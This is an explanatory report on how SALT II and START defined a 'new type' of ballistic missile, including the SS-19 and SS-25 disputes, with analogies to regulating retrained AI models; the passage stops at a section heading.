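# "New type" rules for ballistic missiles in SALT II and START, and how similar rules might apply to retrained AI models

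## Why does a treaty need to say when a missile is new?

A new-type rule is a provision in an arms control treaty for deciding when a modified ballistic missile counts as a different missile from the one it was based on. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote such rules into two treaties on long-range nuclear weapons: SALT II, signed in 1979 after the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. Both rules compare a missile with earlier ones on a few features that the other side could hope to measure, such as length and weight, and set a percentage limit for most of them (five percent in SALT II). A missile that differs from the earlier ones by more than the limit in even one feature is a new type.

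Governments that regulate artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because developers keep training a model after they first release it. How much the missile rules can help depends on what they were for, which is easiest to see from the 1972 agreement that lacked them.

### The parts of a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometers, the shortest distance between the mainland United States and the mainland Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) serves the same purpose but is launched at sea. Either missile's engines burn for a few minutes, and then its payload coasts to the target.

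Most of the missile is liquid or solid propellant, packed into stages, which are rocket sections that fire in turn and drop away when empty. The US State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* counts a section as a stage only if its engine can add more than 1,000 meters per second to the speed of whatever it carries. Without a number, the two governments could have argued about whether the device on top that aims the warheads was a stage or cargo, since it may have small motors of its own.

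A missile's purpose is to deliver its cargo, which consists of one or more reentry vehicles, any decoys, and any mechanism that aims and releases them. The reentry vehicles carry the warheads and are built to survive the descent through the atmosphere. When one missile carries several reentry vehicles that can go to separate targets, they are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles).

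The rest of this report refers to two weights, launch weight and throw-weight. SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project), defines launch weight as the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight is the weight of what the missile delivers (reentry vehicles, the devices for aiming and releasing them, and decoys). For the Soviet SS-19, the missile at the center of this section, *UR-100 (SS-19)*, a data page from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a launch weight of 105,600 kilograms and a payload of 3,355 kilograms in six MIRVs, or about three percent of the launch weight. A designer could increase such a payload by a third, with some loss of range, and the launch weight would rise by about one percent.

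Throw-weight worried American officials more than any other number. A missile with more throw-weight can carry larger warheads or more of them. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, describes the fear that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs and large throw-weights might destroy the American Minuteman ICBMs in their silos in a surprise attack. But the Air Force thought the danger to Minuteman was grossly exaggerated, the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered such a strike extremely unlikely, and analysts at the National Security Council pointed out that American submarines could retaliate whatever happened to the silos. The fear still shaped what American negotiators wanted from a treaty, though they did not get it in 1972.

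### SALT I and the SS-19

The first round of talks ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defenses and a five-year *Interim Agreement* on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers by barring both sides from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with an estimated 1,618. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* recounts that the negotiators looked for limits each side could check without entering the other's territory, so they relied on "national technical means", a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. Launchers suited this approach because a satellite can photograph a silo, though it is much worse at showing which missile is inside.

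Article IV allowed both sides to modernize and replace the missiles inside their silos. This freedom also benefited the United States, which was fitting MIRVs to its own missiles. Two provisions were supposed to limit replacement. Article II banned the conversion of launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, and an agreed interpretation banned any significant increase in the dimensions of a silo. On the day of signing, the delegations agreed that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent.

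The two sides never agreed on what made a missile "heavy." The American delegation had proposed a dividing line in cubic meters, and the Soviet delegation replied that no definition was necessary because both sides knew what "light" and "heavy" meant and could tell the two classes apart. On May 26, 1972, the American delegation issued its own statement regretting the lack of a common definition. It declared that the United States would treat as heavy any ICBM with a "volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then in service on either side, which was the Soviet SS-11.

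Within three years the Soviet Union was replacing SS-11s with SS-19s. The table compares the SS-11's dimensions, from RussianSpaceWeb, a website on Russian rocketry, with the CSIS figures for the first model of the SS-19.

| | SS-11, first version | SS-11, later versions | SS-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 16.5 to 16.9 m | about 19 m | 24.0 m |
| Diameter | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.5 m |
| Launch weight | 39 to 42 metric tons | about 50 metric tons | 105.6 metric tons |

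By the account of the Federation of American Scientists, in FAS's *UR-100N / SS-19 STILLETO*, the throw-weight more than tripled.

Volume, the measure the Americans had chosen for their statement, is the hardest to establish. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a report from a conservative think tank critical of the talks, put the SS-11 at 69 cubic meters and the SS-19 at about 100, an increase of 45 percent. The foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) put the increase at more than 60 percent. If the missiles are treated as plain cylinders, the dimensions in the table give about 60 and 118 cubic meters, nearly double. An SS-11 with those dimensions could not have had a volume of 69 cubic meters, so the Western estimate either was too high or was for something other than the bare missile. Nobody doubted that the SS-19 was much bigger,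 but a rule with a percentage in it needs closer agreement on what to measure and how.

The silo limit did not stop the SS-19 because a silo is wider than the missile inside it, and a designer can use some of the gap to fit a wider missile. The SS-19 was a quarter wider than the SS-11, while its silo could grow by 15 percent at most, so the new missile filled more of its silo. American intelligence had not been sure in advance whether the silos would need modification. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, reported that at a September 1973 briefing the CIA expected modifications for the SS-19, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency did not fully agree (Weiss (1973), in *SALT Verification Panel Meeting*). According to the 1978 Heritage Foundation report, intelligence sources ultimately detected no enlargement beyond the permitted 10 to 15 percent.

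The limit was also looser than it sounds. A silo is roughly a cylinder, and its volume grows with the depth and with the square of the diameter:

- 15 percent more depth gives 15 percent more volume.
- 15 percent more diameter gives 32 percent more, since 1.15² is 1.32.
- 15 percent more of both gives 52 percent more, since 1.15³ is 1.52.

Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, insisted that the record of the talks ruled out the last reading, and that the 15 percent applied to one dimension or to some combination of the two. The text did not make that plain, but SALT II later did by capping the increase in a silo's internal volume at 32 percent, which is what a 15 percent increase in diameter alone produces. SALT II also fixed the baseline, meaning the reference values from which the parties measure a change. It defined the "original" silo as the silo as it stood on May 26, 1972, or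 on the day it became operational if that came later. Without such a date, a government could enlarge a silo by the permitted amount, call the result the original, and enlarge it again.

The State Department told Congress in 1978 that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The Soviet delegation had maintained throughout that the agreement needed no definition of a heavy missile, and had made clear that it did not accept the American statement. One party's declaration does not bind another party that has openly declined to join it. Even the hostile 1978 Heritage Foundation report conceded that the new Soviet missiles went against the American idea of the agreement's spirit but not its letter.

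The resentment still had a real basis. In June 1972 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had assured members of Congress that the ban on converting light launchers to heavy ones was backed by verifiable criteria, and he cited the limit on silos. He had also warned that "legalistic interpretations" of the agreement would endanger the new relationship with Moscow. When the SS-19 appeared, critics of the talks could say, correctly, that the administration had promised the Senate a safeguard that did not work. It is more doubtful that Moscow had deceived anyone, because its negotiators had openly refused to accept the Americans' definition of a heavy missile.

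The two governments did learn from it. A briefing paper for President Ford, in the Ford Presidential Library's *NSC Meeting, 7/25/1975* (1975), reported as a breakthrough that the Soviets had agreed to define a heavy missile and had proposed gross weight as the measure, though the office of the American defense secretary still preferred throw-weight. SALT II used both. It defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM in service when the treaty was signed, which the treaty's agreed understandings identified as the SS-19. The weapon that Americans had called an illegitimate heavy missile thus set the official upper limit for light ones. START replaced the comparison with fixed limits of 106,000 kilograms of launch weight or 4,350 kilograms of throw-weight. The launch-weight limit is just 400 kilograms above the CSIS figure for the SS-19.

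### Identity and consequence

SALT I barred heavy missiles from silos for light ones but gave no test for which missiles were heavy. It had neither a test nor a restriction for new missiles, so a replacement could be as new as its designers liked.

A new-type rule has to define when a missile counts as new and specify what follows if it does. The same definition can carry mild or harsh consequences. Under SALT II the consequence was close to a ban, since each side could flight-test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, and it had to be light. START let both sides develop new types of light missile but counted each new type separately from the old ones. The harsher the consequence, the more a government can gain by disputing whether a missile is new. For example, a government that has already used its one new type under SALT II will want to call its next missile a modification.

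A missile's name does not show whether the missile is new. The Soviets called the SS-11 the UR-100 and the SS-19 the UR-100N, as if the SS-19 were another version of the SS-11, although its launch weight was more than double. Western analysts gave the SS-19 its own number but kept the old one for the UR-100K, an SS-11 with a longer first stage. According to FAS's *UR-100 / SS-11 SEGO*, the UR-100K gained eight tons of launch weight and 60 percent in throw-weight. Eight tons is about a fifth of what the first SS-11s weighed. Either an old or a new label could be defended for such missiles, so the negotiators of SALT II turned to measurements.

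Of the two treaties with new-type rules, only START entered into force. President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed SALT II on June 18, 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Each government still promised to observe it as long as the other did. That arrangement lasted, despite American charges of Soviet violations, until President Reagan abandoned it on May 26, 1986, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The two countries signed START in Moscow on July 31, 1991, and it was legally binding from December 1994 to December 2009.

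### The same question for AI models

The AI models that regulators worry about consist mainly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Pre-training, the first and usually general stage, produces a base model. Post-training is all later training of that base model, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, and fine-tuning, which trains it further on chosen data and changes some or all of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes abilities to a new set of weights without copying the old set. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

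Developers may repeat post-training many times without changing the model's name, while other companies fine-tune their own copies. After twenty updates, a model can have quite different abilities under its original name, or nearly the same weights under a new one. Missile names also carried over, with the UR-100N keeping a family name and the UR-100K keeping a number. If a law requires safety tests for every new model, somebody has to decide which updates produced a new model.

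## How did SALT II define a new type?

SALT II defines a new type in Article IV, paragraph 9, and in the agreed statements attached to it. The negotiators took about two years to settle the definition, partly because they were also deciding how many new missiles to allow, and each side judged a proposed definition by how it would affect the missile it planned to build next.

### From a total ban to one new missile each

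In March 1977 Cyrus Vance, President Carter's secretary of state, proposed to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both sides stop creating and deploying new types of ICBM and limit missile tests, according to a Soviet record held by the Wilson Center (1977). The first American definition of "new" was so strict that almost any worthwhile improvement would have produced a new type. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that in July 1977 Carter's advisers decided to count an ICBM as new if it had a new booster (the stages that lift the payload) or a changed payload or guidance system.

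Most Soviet counterproposals left room for a new ICBM with a single reentry vehicle. In August 1977 Moscow was offering to ban only new types with MIRVs, and Carter, in *Memorandum From President Carter to Vice President Mondale, Secretary of State Vance*, told his negotiators to keep pressing for a ban on all new types. In April 1978 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to include that ban in the treaty if each side could exempt one type without MIRVs, as Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*. The United States was planning the MX, which would carry ten reentry vehicles, and had no plans for a new ICBM without MIRVs.

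By July 1978, the United States and the Soviet Union had each offered a complete ban on new types. The American ban would have run only through 1980, for the life of a short protocol attached to the treaty. The Soviet ban would have run through 1985, as long as the treaty itself, and would have stopped the MX. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the July talks, Vance called the Soviet offer constructive but proposed instead that each side could test one new type through 1985 and deploy none. That afternoon, Gromyko asked whether Washington would give way on its other demands, including limits on the Soviet Backfire bomber, if Moscow let each side test and deploy one new ICBM, with or without MIRVs. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) gives a simpler account, in which the Carter administration proposed a ban on all new types, the Soviets refused,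 and the two sides agreed on one new missile each.

By September 1978 Carter had approved one new type for each side, provided it was light. In the final treaty, "light" meant no heavier than the SS-19. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* sets out the full American package, which no longer limited new submarine missiles. SALT II's new-type rule therefore covers only ICBMs. Either side could replace its submarine missiles with new types, as long as none carried more than fourteen reentry vehicles or was heavier than the SS-19.

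### Settling on five percent

The delegations in Geneva were still arguing about the definition of a new type in May 1979. At the end of September 1978, Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told the president that they could settle it quickly because Gromyko had shown flexibility.

The American delegation wanted to let an existing missile grow or shrink by up to 5 percent in the listed features, while the Soviets wanted to allow decreases of up to 20 percent. Although the Americans feared large Soviet missiles, they objected to this allowance for smaller ones because they worried that new designs would be presented as existing missiles. The State Department's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership*, which Vance gave Dobrynin on February 2, 1979, argued that decreases of up to 20 percent would let a broad range of new designs pass as modified versions of the SS-17, SS-18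 and SS-19. The Soviet figure would have allowed a "modified" SS-19 to be 21 tons lighter than the existing one.

The Americans also considered what they could measure. In a memorandum from early 1979, Brzezinski told Carter that the delegation had authority to relax its definition somewhat "to coincide with our verification capability", and that it should use this concession to get the Soviets to agree to plus or minus 5 percent. A 1 percent limit would have been of no use to the United States because it could not detect a change that small.

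By mid-May the Soviets had accepted 5 percent in both directions, except that they wanted to be able to test an existing missile with a much lighter payload and launch weight. Brzezinski told Carter that the Americans had agreed to this because the Soviets might want to take warheads off a missile and still have it land on Kamchatka, the peninsula where their test flights ended. A missile flies farther with a lighter payload, so they would have to take out fuel too.

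The Soviets' proposed text in Geneva did not mention fuel. American intelligence had reports of a new, lighter Soviet missile meant to replace the SS-11, and Brzezinski suspected that Moscow would use the loose wording to pass it off as a modification and still develop its one permitted new type. He warned that the Senate might well reject a treaty that allowed two new Soviet missiles. Carter wrote in the margin that they should "head this off now". The treaty he signed a month later included a condition about fuel.

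### What the text counts as new

FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) gives the treaty together with its agreed statements and common understandings, and most of the definition is in these attachments. Paragraph 9 itself bans the flight-testing and deployment of new types of ICBM, meaning types that had not flown by May 1, 1979, and then allows each side one new light type. The First Agreed Statement makes an ICBM new if it differs from the ICBMs flown by that date in any one of these respects:

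- the number of stages
- the length
- the largest diameter
- the launch weight
- the throw-weight
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage

A difference in length, diameter or either of the two weights counts only if it is "in excess of five percent", so a missile exactly 5 percent longer than its predecessor is still the old type. Decreases count too, so a missile 6 percent shorter is a new type. The other two features have no tolerance because stages come in whole numbers and each burns either liquid or solid propellant.

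One difference was enough to make a missile a new type under SALT II. If the treaty had required two or three differences, or had averaged them, a designer could have raised the throw-weight by half, kept everything else the same, and avoided having the missile count as a new type.

The text is less exact about the older missiles used for comparison. It refers to "those ICBMs" already flown without saying which of them a missile in question has to resemble, or who chooses. The sensible reading is that it must match a single older missile on every point, since otherwise a designer could take the length of one and the throw-weight of another. The treaty lists the greatest number of reentry vehicles tested on each MIRVed missile but gives no missile's length or weight. It set the baseline by date, so each government had to work out for itself what the other's missiles had measured on that date.

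### An invented missile

Suppose a government tested an ICBM before May 1979. The missile was 20 meters long and 1.8 meters in diameter, with a launch weight of 50 metric tons and a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. It had three solid-fueled stages and carried three 200-kilogram reentry vehicles, plus 400 kilograms of decoys and aiming equipment.

| Feature | Tested missile | Range for the same type |
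|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 m | 19.0 to 21.0 m |
| Largest diameter | 1.8 m | 1.71 to 1.89 m |
| Launch weight | 50 metric tons | 47.5 to 52.5 metric tons |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 950 to 1,050 kg |
| Stages | three | three |
| Propellant | solid in all stages | solid in all stages |

The government's engineers first lengthen the bottom stage and install a better guidance system. The missile is now 20.8 meters long and weighs 52 tons, with a throw-weight of 1,040 kilograms. Each figure has risen by 4 percent, so the missile is still the old type. The new guidance might make it far more accurate, but that doesn't affect its type.

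In another version, they keep the dimensions and launch weight the same but use lighter casings and a more energetic solid propellant. This raises the throw-weight by 10 percent, to 1,100 kilograms, which makes the missile a new type. The extra 100 kilograms are only 0.2 percent of the launch weight, so a photograph of the missile would not reveal them.

In the third modification, the engineers remove one reentry vehicle and three tons of propellant. Throw-weight falls by 20 percent, to 800 kilograms, and launch weight falls by 6.4 percent, to 46.8 tons. The missile would be a new type under the 5 percent rule alone, but it remains the old type because of the exception that the Soviets had asked for and Brzezinski had worried about.

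Under that exception, a government can test or deploy a missile with fewer reentry vehicles or decoys than the maximum flown on that missile by May 1, 1979, no matter how much weight this saves. It can also load less propellant, but only if the missile also carries fewer reentry vehicles or decoys and these reductions account for all of the lost weight. Removing three tons of propellant and nothing else would make the invented missile a new type. The exception does not cover changes in length or diameter.

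The Americans had insisted on the condition about the cause of the weight loss, and it makes the rule harder to apply. If the engineers had reached 46.8 tons and 800 kilograms by designing smaller stages, the missile would be new, even if its length stayed within 5 percent. An outside observer who measured both weights perfectly would still have to find out why they had fallen.

### Freezing the permitted new type

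The one new missile each side could build had no earlier version as a baseline, so the negotiators had to decide when its design became fixed. The Americans wanted to treat a missile as developed after 20 tests. The Soviets wanted to wait until deployment, which would have let a government develop several missiles during the treaty and deploy them all once it expired. In an early 1979 memorandum, Brzezinski called this an important loophole.

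Under the Second Agreed Statement, the number of stages and the type of propellant in each stage were fixed from the first launch. The length, diameter and weights could change until the twenty-fifth launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. After that, no missile of the type could differ from the final values by more than 5 percent. Each government also had to notify the other promptly of the dates of the first launch and the launch that set the final values, so that both would know when the limits took effect.

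Over the last twelve flights before the freeze (launches 14 to 25, if testing went on that long), no value could differ by more than 10 percent from the corresponding value on any other of the twelve. Launch weights of 48 and 52 tons, about 8 percent apart, would pass, but 46 and 52 tons would not. Without this limit, a government could have flown two rather different missiles as its one new type and decided at the end which to keep. It would also have been hard to say what value the twenty-fifth launch had established. The limit matches the later tolerance of plus or minus 5 percent, because two missiles at opposite ends of that band are about 10 percent apart.

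In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*, Brezhnev (1979) listed several late American proposals that he said made "no practical sense" given what the two sides had already agreed. One was the limit on spread, which then applied to the last ten tests. He added that each side had developed its own way of resolving technical questions over the years. This was a reasonable complaint, because a limit on variation is hardest on whichever country changes its designs more during testing. The negotiators kept the limit and extended it from ten flights to twelve. Brezhnev also listed a proposal that each reentry vehicle on the new type weigh at least 4 percent of the throw-weight, which is not among the treaty's limits on that missile.

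The new type could carry up to ten reentry vehicles, the most either side had flight-tested on an ICBM. Gromyko had wanted six, but the Americans insisted on ten, which suited the MX. The freeze also applied to this number, so a government that had tested its new missile with at most eight by the launch at which the freeze took effect could not later give it ten.

### The half-throw-weight rule

Paragraph 10 bars either side from giving an existing type of missile more reentry vehicles than it had flown with by May 1, 1979. The limit was six for the SS-19 and ten for the larger SS-18. A government could prepare to exceed that limit without yet breaking it, for instance by flying a missile with one small reentry vehicle and a large aiming device that could handle several.

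One of the agreed statements to paragraph 10 prevents this. If an existing type of ICBM carries a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle must weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight. Suppose the invented missile had always carried one reentry vehicle with an aiming device and decoys. If the reentry vehicle weighed 300 kilograms, the other equipment would make up 700 kilograms of the throw-weight, and the government could later replace most of it with two more reentry vehicles of the same kind. If the reentry vehicle weighed 500 kilograms, a second one would use up the entire throw-weight and leave nothing for the aiming device.

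Designers could make the reentry vehicles lighter, so the same statement also sets minimum weights. On an old type with several reentry vehicles, none can weigh less than the lightest already flown on that type. On an old type with a single reentry vehicle and no aiming device, the reentry vehicle cannot weigh less than the lightest one on any of that country's MIRVed ICBMs.

These rules apply only to types flown by May 1, 1979. A government that presents a missile as a modification of an old one must therefore meet the 5 percent limits and, where it applies, the half-throw-weight rule. The one declared new type is exempt from the half-throw-weight rule.

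### Why the baseline does not move

The baseline of May 1, 1979, stops permitted changes to a missile from adding up, just as the fixed date for the "original" silo does for changes to silos. If each new version became the reference for the next, the invented 50-ton missile could grow to 52.5 tons, then 55.1, then 57.9, without any step exceeding the 5 percent limit. Fifteen such steps would bring it to 104 tons, since 1.05¹⁵ is about 2.08. The SS-19 was heavier than the later versions of the SS-11 by about the same factor.

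Under SALT II, the second step, to 55.1 tons, is more than 10 percent above the original 50 and makes the missile new. Every version the government builds, in whatever order, must stay between 47.5 and 52.5 tons unless the exception for lighter payloads covers it. The same rule applies to the permitted new type, except that its reference values come from its own closing launch.

Carter's staff had asked for an agreed cutoff date in early 1979 and suggested April 15 or the day of signature. The final date was seven weeks before the treaty was signed, so neither government could fly an unfinished missile just before the signing and have it count as an existing type.

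A drawback of a fixed baseline is that every ICBM flown before the date stays in it permanently, including designs from the 1960s. So a government can present a modern missile as an update of a very old one, as the Soviet Union later did with the SS-25. The older the reference missile, the less the other side may know about its exact weight.

### What the list left out

The list omits accuracy, guidance and warhead yield. In 1977 the Carter administration had wanted the definition to include guidance. As late as July 1978 Vance was asking for limits on changes to individual stages and to the post-boost vehicle, the device that aims and releases the reentry vehicles. The final text covers stages only by their number and propellant, and counts the post-boost vehicle only as part of throw-weight.

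These omissions allowed a government to install a new guidance system on every missile it had, or fit a more powerful warhead as long as the weights stayed within their limits. For an attack on a hardened target such as a missile silo, accuracy matters more than yield. By the usual approximation, a warhead's effectiveness rises with its yield to the power of two-thirds and falls with the square of the distance by which it misses, so halving the miss distance does as much as multiplying the yield by eight. The new-type rule did not limit accuracy, the quality that most endangered the Minuteman silos.

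A country could also replace a missile completely without creating a new type. Even if every stage were a new design, the treaty would treat the missile as the older one if the number of stages, propellant types, dimensions and weights matched closely enough. The definition depends on this resemblance, regardless of whether the designers started from the older missile.

The negotiators did control components in one case. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, a light three-stage ICBM. In a common understanding, it also agreed not to produce the missile's third stage, reentry vehicle or aiming device. That was workable for one known missile, but a general rule about components would have required each side to recognize a changed part inside the other's missiles by national technical means alone.

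Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation to the talks, told the Washington Post that the restriction on new types was only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that Washington had hoped for. He was right about accuracy and yield, but he understated the limits on size and payload. A government that had used its one new type could not legally repeat an increase like the one from the SS-11 to the SS-19. Article X, in the American Presidency Project's text, expressly permitted modernization and replacement wherever the treaty did not restrict them. In a joint statement of principles that accompanied the treaty, also published by FAS, the two governments left further restrictions on new types, and on modernizing existing ones, to the next round of talks.

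## Was the Soviet SS-25 a second new type?

The SS-25 was a second new type, judging by the throw-weights that the Soviet Union declared under START. But it declared those figures years after the dispute over the missile, which peaked between 1983 and 1986. At that time, only the Soviet Union knew the throw-weight of the older missile used for comparison.

### Two missiles from Plesetsk

In late October 1982 the Soviet Union began flying a new ICBM with ten reentry vehicles from Plesetsk, its northern test center. American analysts called it the SS-X-24 (they dropped the X once a missile became operational), and Moscow declared it the one new type that SALT II permitted. A second missile, the SS-X-25, flew from Plesetsk on February 8, 1983. It had three solid-fueled stages and a single reentry vehicle, and could be launched from a truck. According to the Federation of American Scientists'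 *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), John Pike and Jonathan Rich's review of the American accusations, Moscow at first gave no formal explanation of the second missile, but when Washington asked, called it a permitted modernization of the SS-13.

The SS-13 was a strange missile to modernize, but it was the only one eligible under SALT II. The Soviets had developed it in the 1960s and put only 60 in silos (Federation of American Scientists, *RT-2* data page), because it carried a small payload and its motors aged quickly. SALT II allowed no change in the number of stages or the type of propellant, so the SS-25 needed a predecessor with three solid-fueled stages. *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, a State Department memorandum (Timbie 1985), lists three earlier Soviet solid-fueled missiles of similar size: the SS-13, the SS-16 and the SS-20. The SS-20's range was too short for an ICBM, and SALT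 II banned the SS-16.

The designers had in fact worked from two mobile missiles, the SS-16 (Temp-2S to the Soviets) and the SS-20 (Pioneer), according to both the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM* and CSIS's *RT-2PM Topol (SS-25)*. The SS-25 also had a weaker link to the SS-13. Alexander Nadiradze, whose Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology designed the SS-25, had taken over the SS-13 program in 1973 and produced its last version. This link was prominent in the Soviet names, since the SS-13 was the RT-2 (later the RT-2P) and the SS-25 became the RT-2PM.

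This ancestry didn't count for or against the Soviet claim, because the test under SALT II was only how closely the missiles resembled each other on the listed features. Their general appearance didn't count either, although Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, told reporters that the SS-25 "doesn't look anything like the SS-13."

Moscow may have planned to use the SS-13 as a loophole. It ordered the development of the SS-25 on July 19, 1977, almost two years before SALT II was signed, so Soviet negotiators could have known what kind of missile they needed to protect. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 to replace the SS-11, much as Brzezinski had feared in May 1979, though it did not use the loose wording on fuel that had worried him. Pike and Rich thought Moscow probably had the SS-13 in mind when the two sides drafted the treaty.

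### From a probable violation to a violation

In early 1983 American officials said privately that the SS-25 differed substantially from the SS-13 in dimensions and throw-weight. That March several agencies reviewed the evidence, and Reagan afterward conceded publicly that it was difficult to find "hard and fast evidence" of a treaty violation. The administration then raised the matter with Dobrynin and in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled complaints about the SALT agreements.

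Reagan sent Congress his first report on Soviet compliance on January 23, 1984. In the accompanying fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984), the administration called the SS-25 a "probable violation" of the limit of one new type, though it described the evidence as "somewhat ambiguous." It accused Moscow of breaking a political commitment. It said SALT II had legally bound both signatories until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty, and that their commitments had been only political since then.

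The first regiment with SS-25s went on duty in July 1985. In October, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed the deployment and called it "an unquestionable violation", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. Other officials told the paper that the Soviets had informed Washington of the deployment earlier that year.

On December 20, 1985, the White House formally found that the SS-25 violated SALT II, in a presidential directive titled *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*. The administration had earlier called the violation only probable, but it now cited "convincing evidence" from nearly three years of SS-25 tests. It based the finding on throw-weight and counted the missile's deployment as a further violation. The treaty would have expired eleven days later if it had been ratified.

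More test flights had improved the American estimate of the SS-25, but they could not improve the estimate of the SS-13, which the Soviets had tested mainly in the 1960s and early 1970s. The percentage difference between the two missiles depended on both estimates, and the SS-13 estimate was still poor.

### The charge that applied either way

The administration's second charge, which did not depend on the SS-13's throw-weight, was that the SS-25's reentry vehicle was too light relative to the missile's throw-weight. For existing types with a single reentry vehicle and an aiming device, SALT II required the reentry vehicle to make up at least half the throw-weight. American intelligence put the SS-25's share at 40 to 50 percent.

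The SS-25 was a violation whether it was a new type or a modified SS-13, although the two charges could not both be true. If it was a new type, it was the second one and therefore forbidden. If it was a modified SS-13, it was an existing type, so the half-throw-weight rule applied and its reentry vehicle was too light.

In January 1984 Reagan was more confident of this fallback charge than of the main one. In his letter to Congress, he said the Soviets were violating a rule on ICBM modernization but had only "probably" violated the limit on new types. This ranking was odd because the fallback charge applied only if the administration was wrong to suspect a new type, and because it rested on the only test for which the United States had data.

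Moscow replied that the real reentry vehicle weighed more than half of the throw-weight, implying that the test missiles had carried a lighter package of instruments instead. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that, with only four or five flights by early 1984, the Americans had no good way to rule this out.

But the explanation made the first charge harder to answer. If a test missile carried a 450-kilogram instrument package and 550 kilograms of other equipment, its throw-weight would be 1,000 kilograms. A real reentry vehicle would have to weigh at least 550 kilograms to make up half of the throw-weight. That would raise the throw-weight to at least 1,100 kilograms, even further from the SS-13's.

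The Soviets had a better argument that they never used. The SS-13 had no aiming device, and SALT II set a looser minimum weight for the reentry vehicle on single-warhead missiles without one. Some American officials expected Moscow to claim that the looser minimum still applied to the SS-25, as a version of the SS-13, even though the SS-25 had an aiming device. Pike and Rich thought the SS-25 would clearly have met that minimum, although they called the argument debatable. It was a weak reading of the text, because the stricter minimum was meant for missiles with an aiming device.

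Pike and Rich also doubted that the SS-25 could carry even one more warhead. Its throw-weight was 1,000 kilograms, so two 450-kilogram reentry vehicles would leave 100 kilograms for everything else. Smaller reentry vehicles would leave more, however, and by early 1987 the Reagan administration expected the Soviets to test a version that might carry several. The data page on the RT-2PM reports at least one later test with four reentry vehicles, but the Soviets did not develop that version further.

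### The Soviet defense

The Soviet government's public position hardly changed in three years. In June 1985 it declared that "there exists no second new type of a Soviet strategic missile" and that it was modernizing the old SS-13 strictly within SALT II. The Soviet government also said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, that the United States was calling the SS-25 new to justify two missiles of its own, the MX and the Midgetman.

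After Weinberger's announcement that October, the Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman Vladimir Lomeiko said that "not one missile" had been deployed in a way that could upset SALT II. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* noted that he did not deny that missiles had been deployed. His answer was consistent with the Soviet position that the SS-25 was a modified SS-13, which would have allowed the Soviet Union to deploy it openly.

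From 1983 the Soviets' technical defense was that the United States had poor data on the payload of the SS-13, the baseline for comparison, and had therefore miscalculated that missile's throw-weight. In June 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, went further and said that Washington had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. The Washington Post reported that he cited technicalities, which the United States rejected. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recently said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's.

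Two errors in opposite directions could have closed much of that gap. Suppose American analysts put the SS-13 at 667 kilograms and the SS-25 at 1,000, a difference of 50 percent. If the true figures were 800 and 840 kilograms, the difference would be exactly 5 percent and the SS-25 would be legal. The analysts would have been wrong by about a sixth on the SS-13 and a fifth on the SS-25. An error that large was conceivable for the SS-13, an obscure missile from the 1960s, but less so for the SS-25, which they had watched for three years.

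Some of the SS-25's increase in throw-weight over the SS-13 might have been a technicality, resulting from where the designers put the guidance equipment. Under SALT II, a device that aimed the reentry vehicle counted toward throw-weight, but guidance equipment built into a missile's last stage did not. The SS-25 had a separate aiming device and the SS-13 had none. Any increase that resulted from this difference still counted under the treaty's definition.

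The Soviets could have answered the charge by disclosing the SS-13's weights, but they would not publish the specifications of their missiles. Steven Miller, who taught defense studies at MIT, recalled in *SALT Shakers* (1985) that they had settled a similar dispute over suspected new silos in the mid-1970s by giving the United States information that the structures did not hold missiles. He wrote that they now refused to discuss compliance with SALT II in the joint commission because the United States had refused to ratify the treaty.

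### American doubts about the charge

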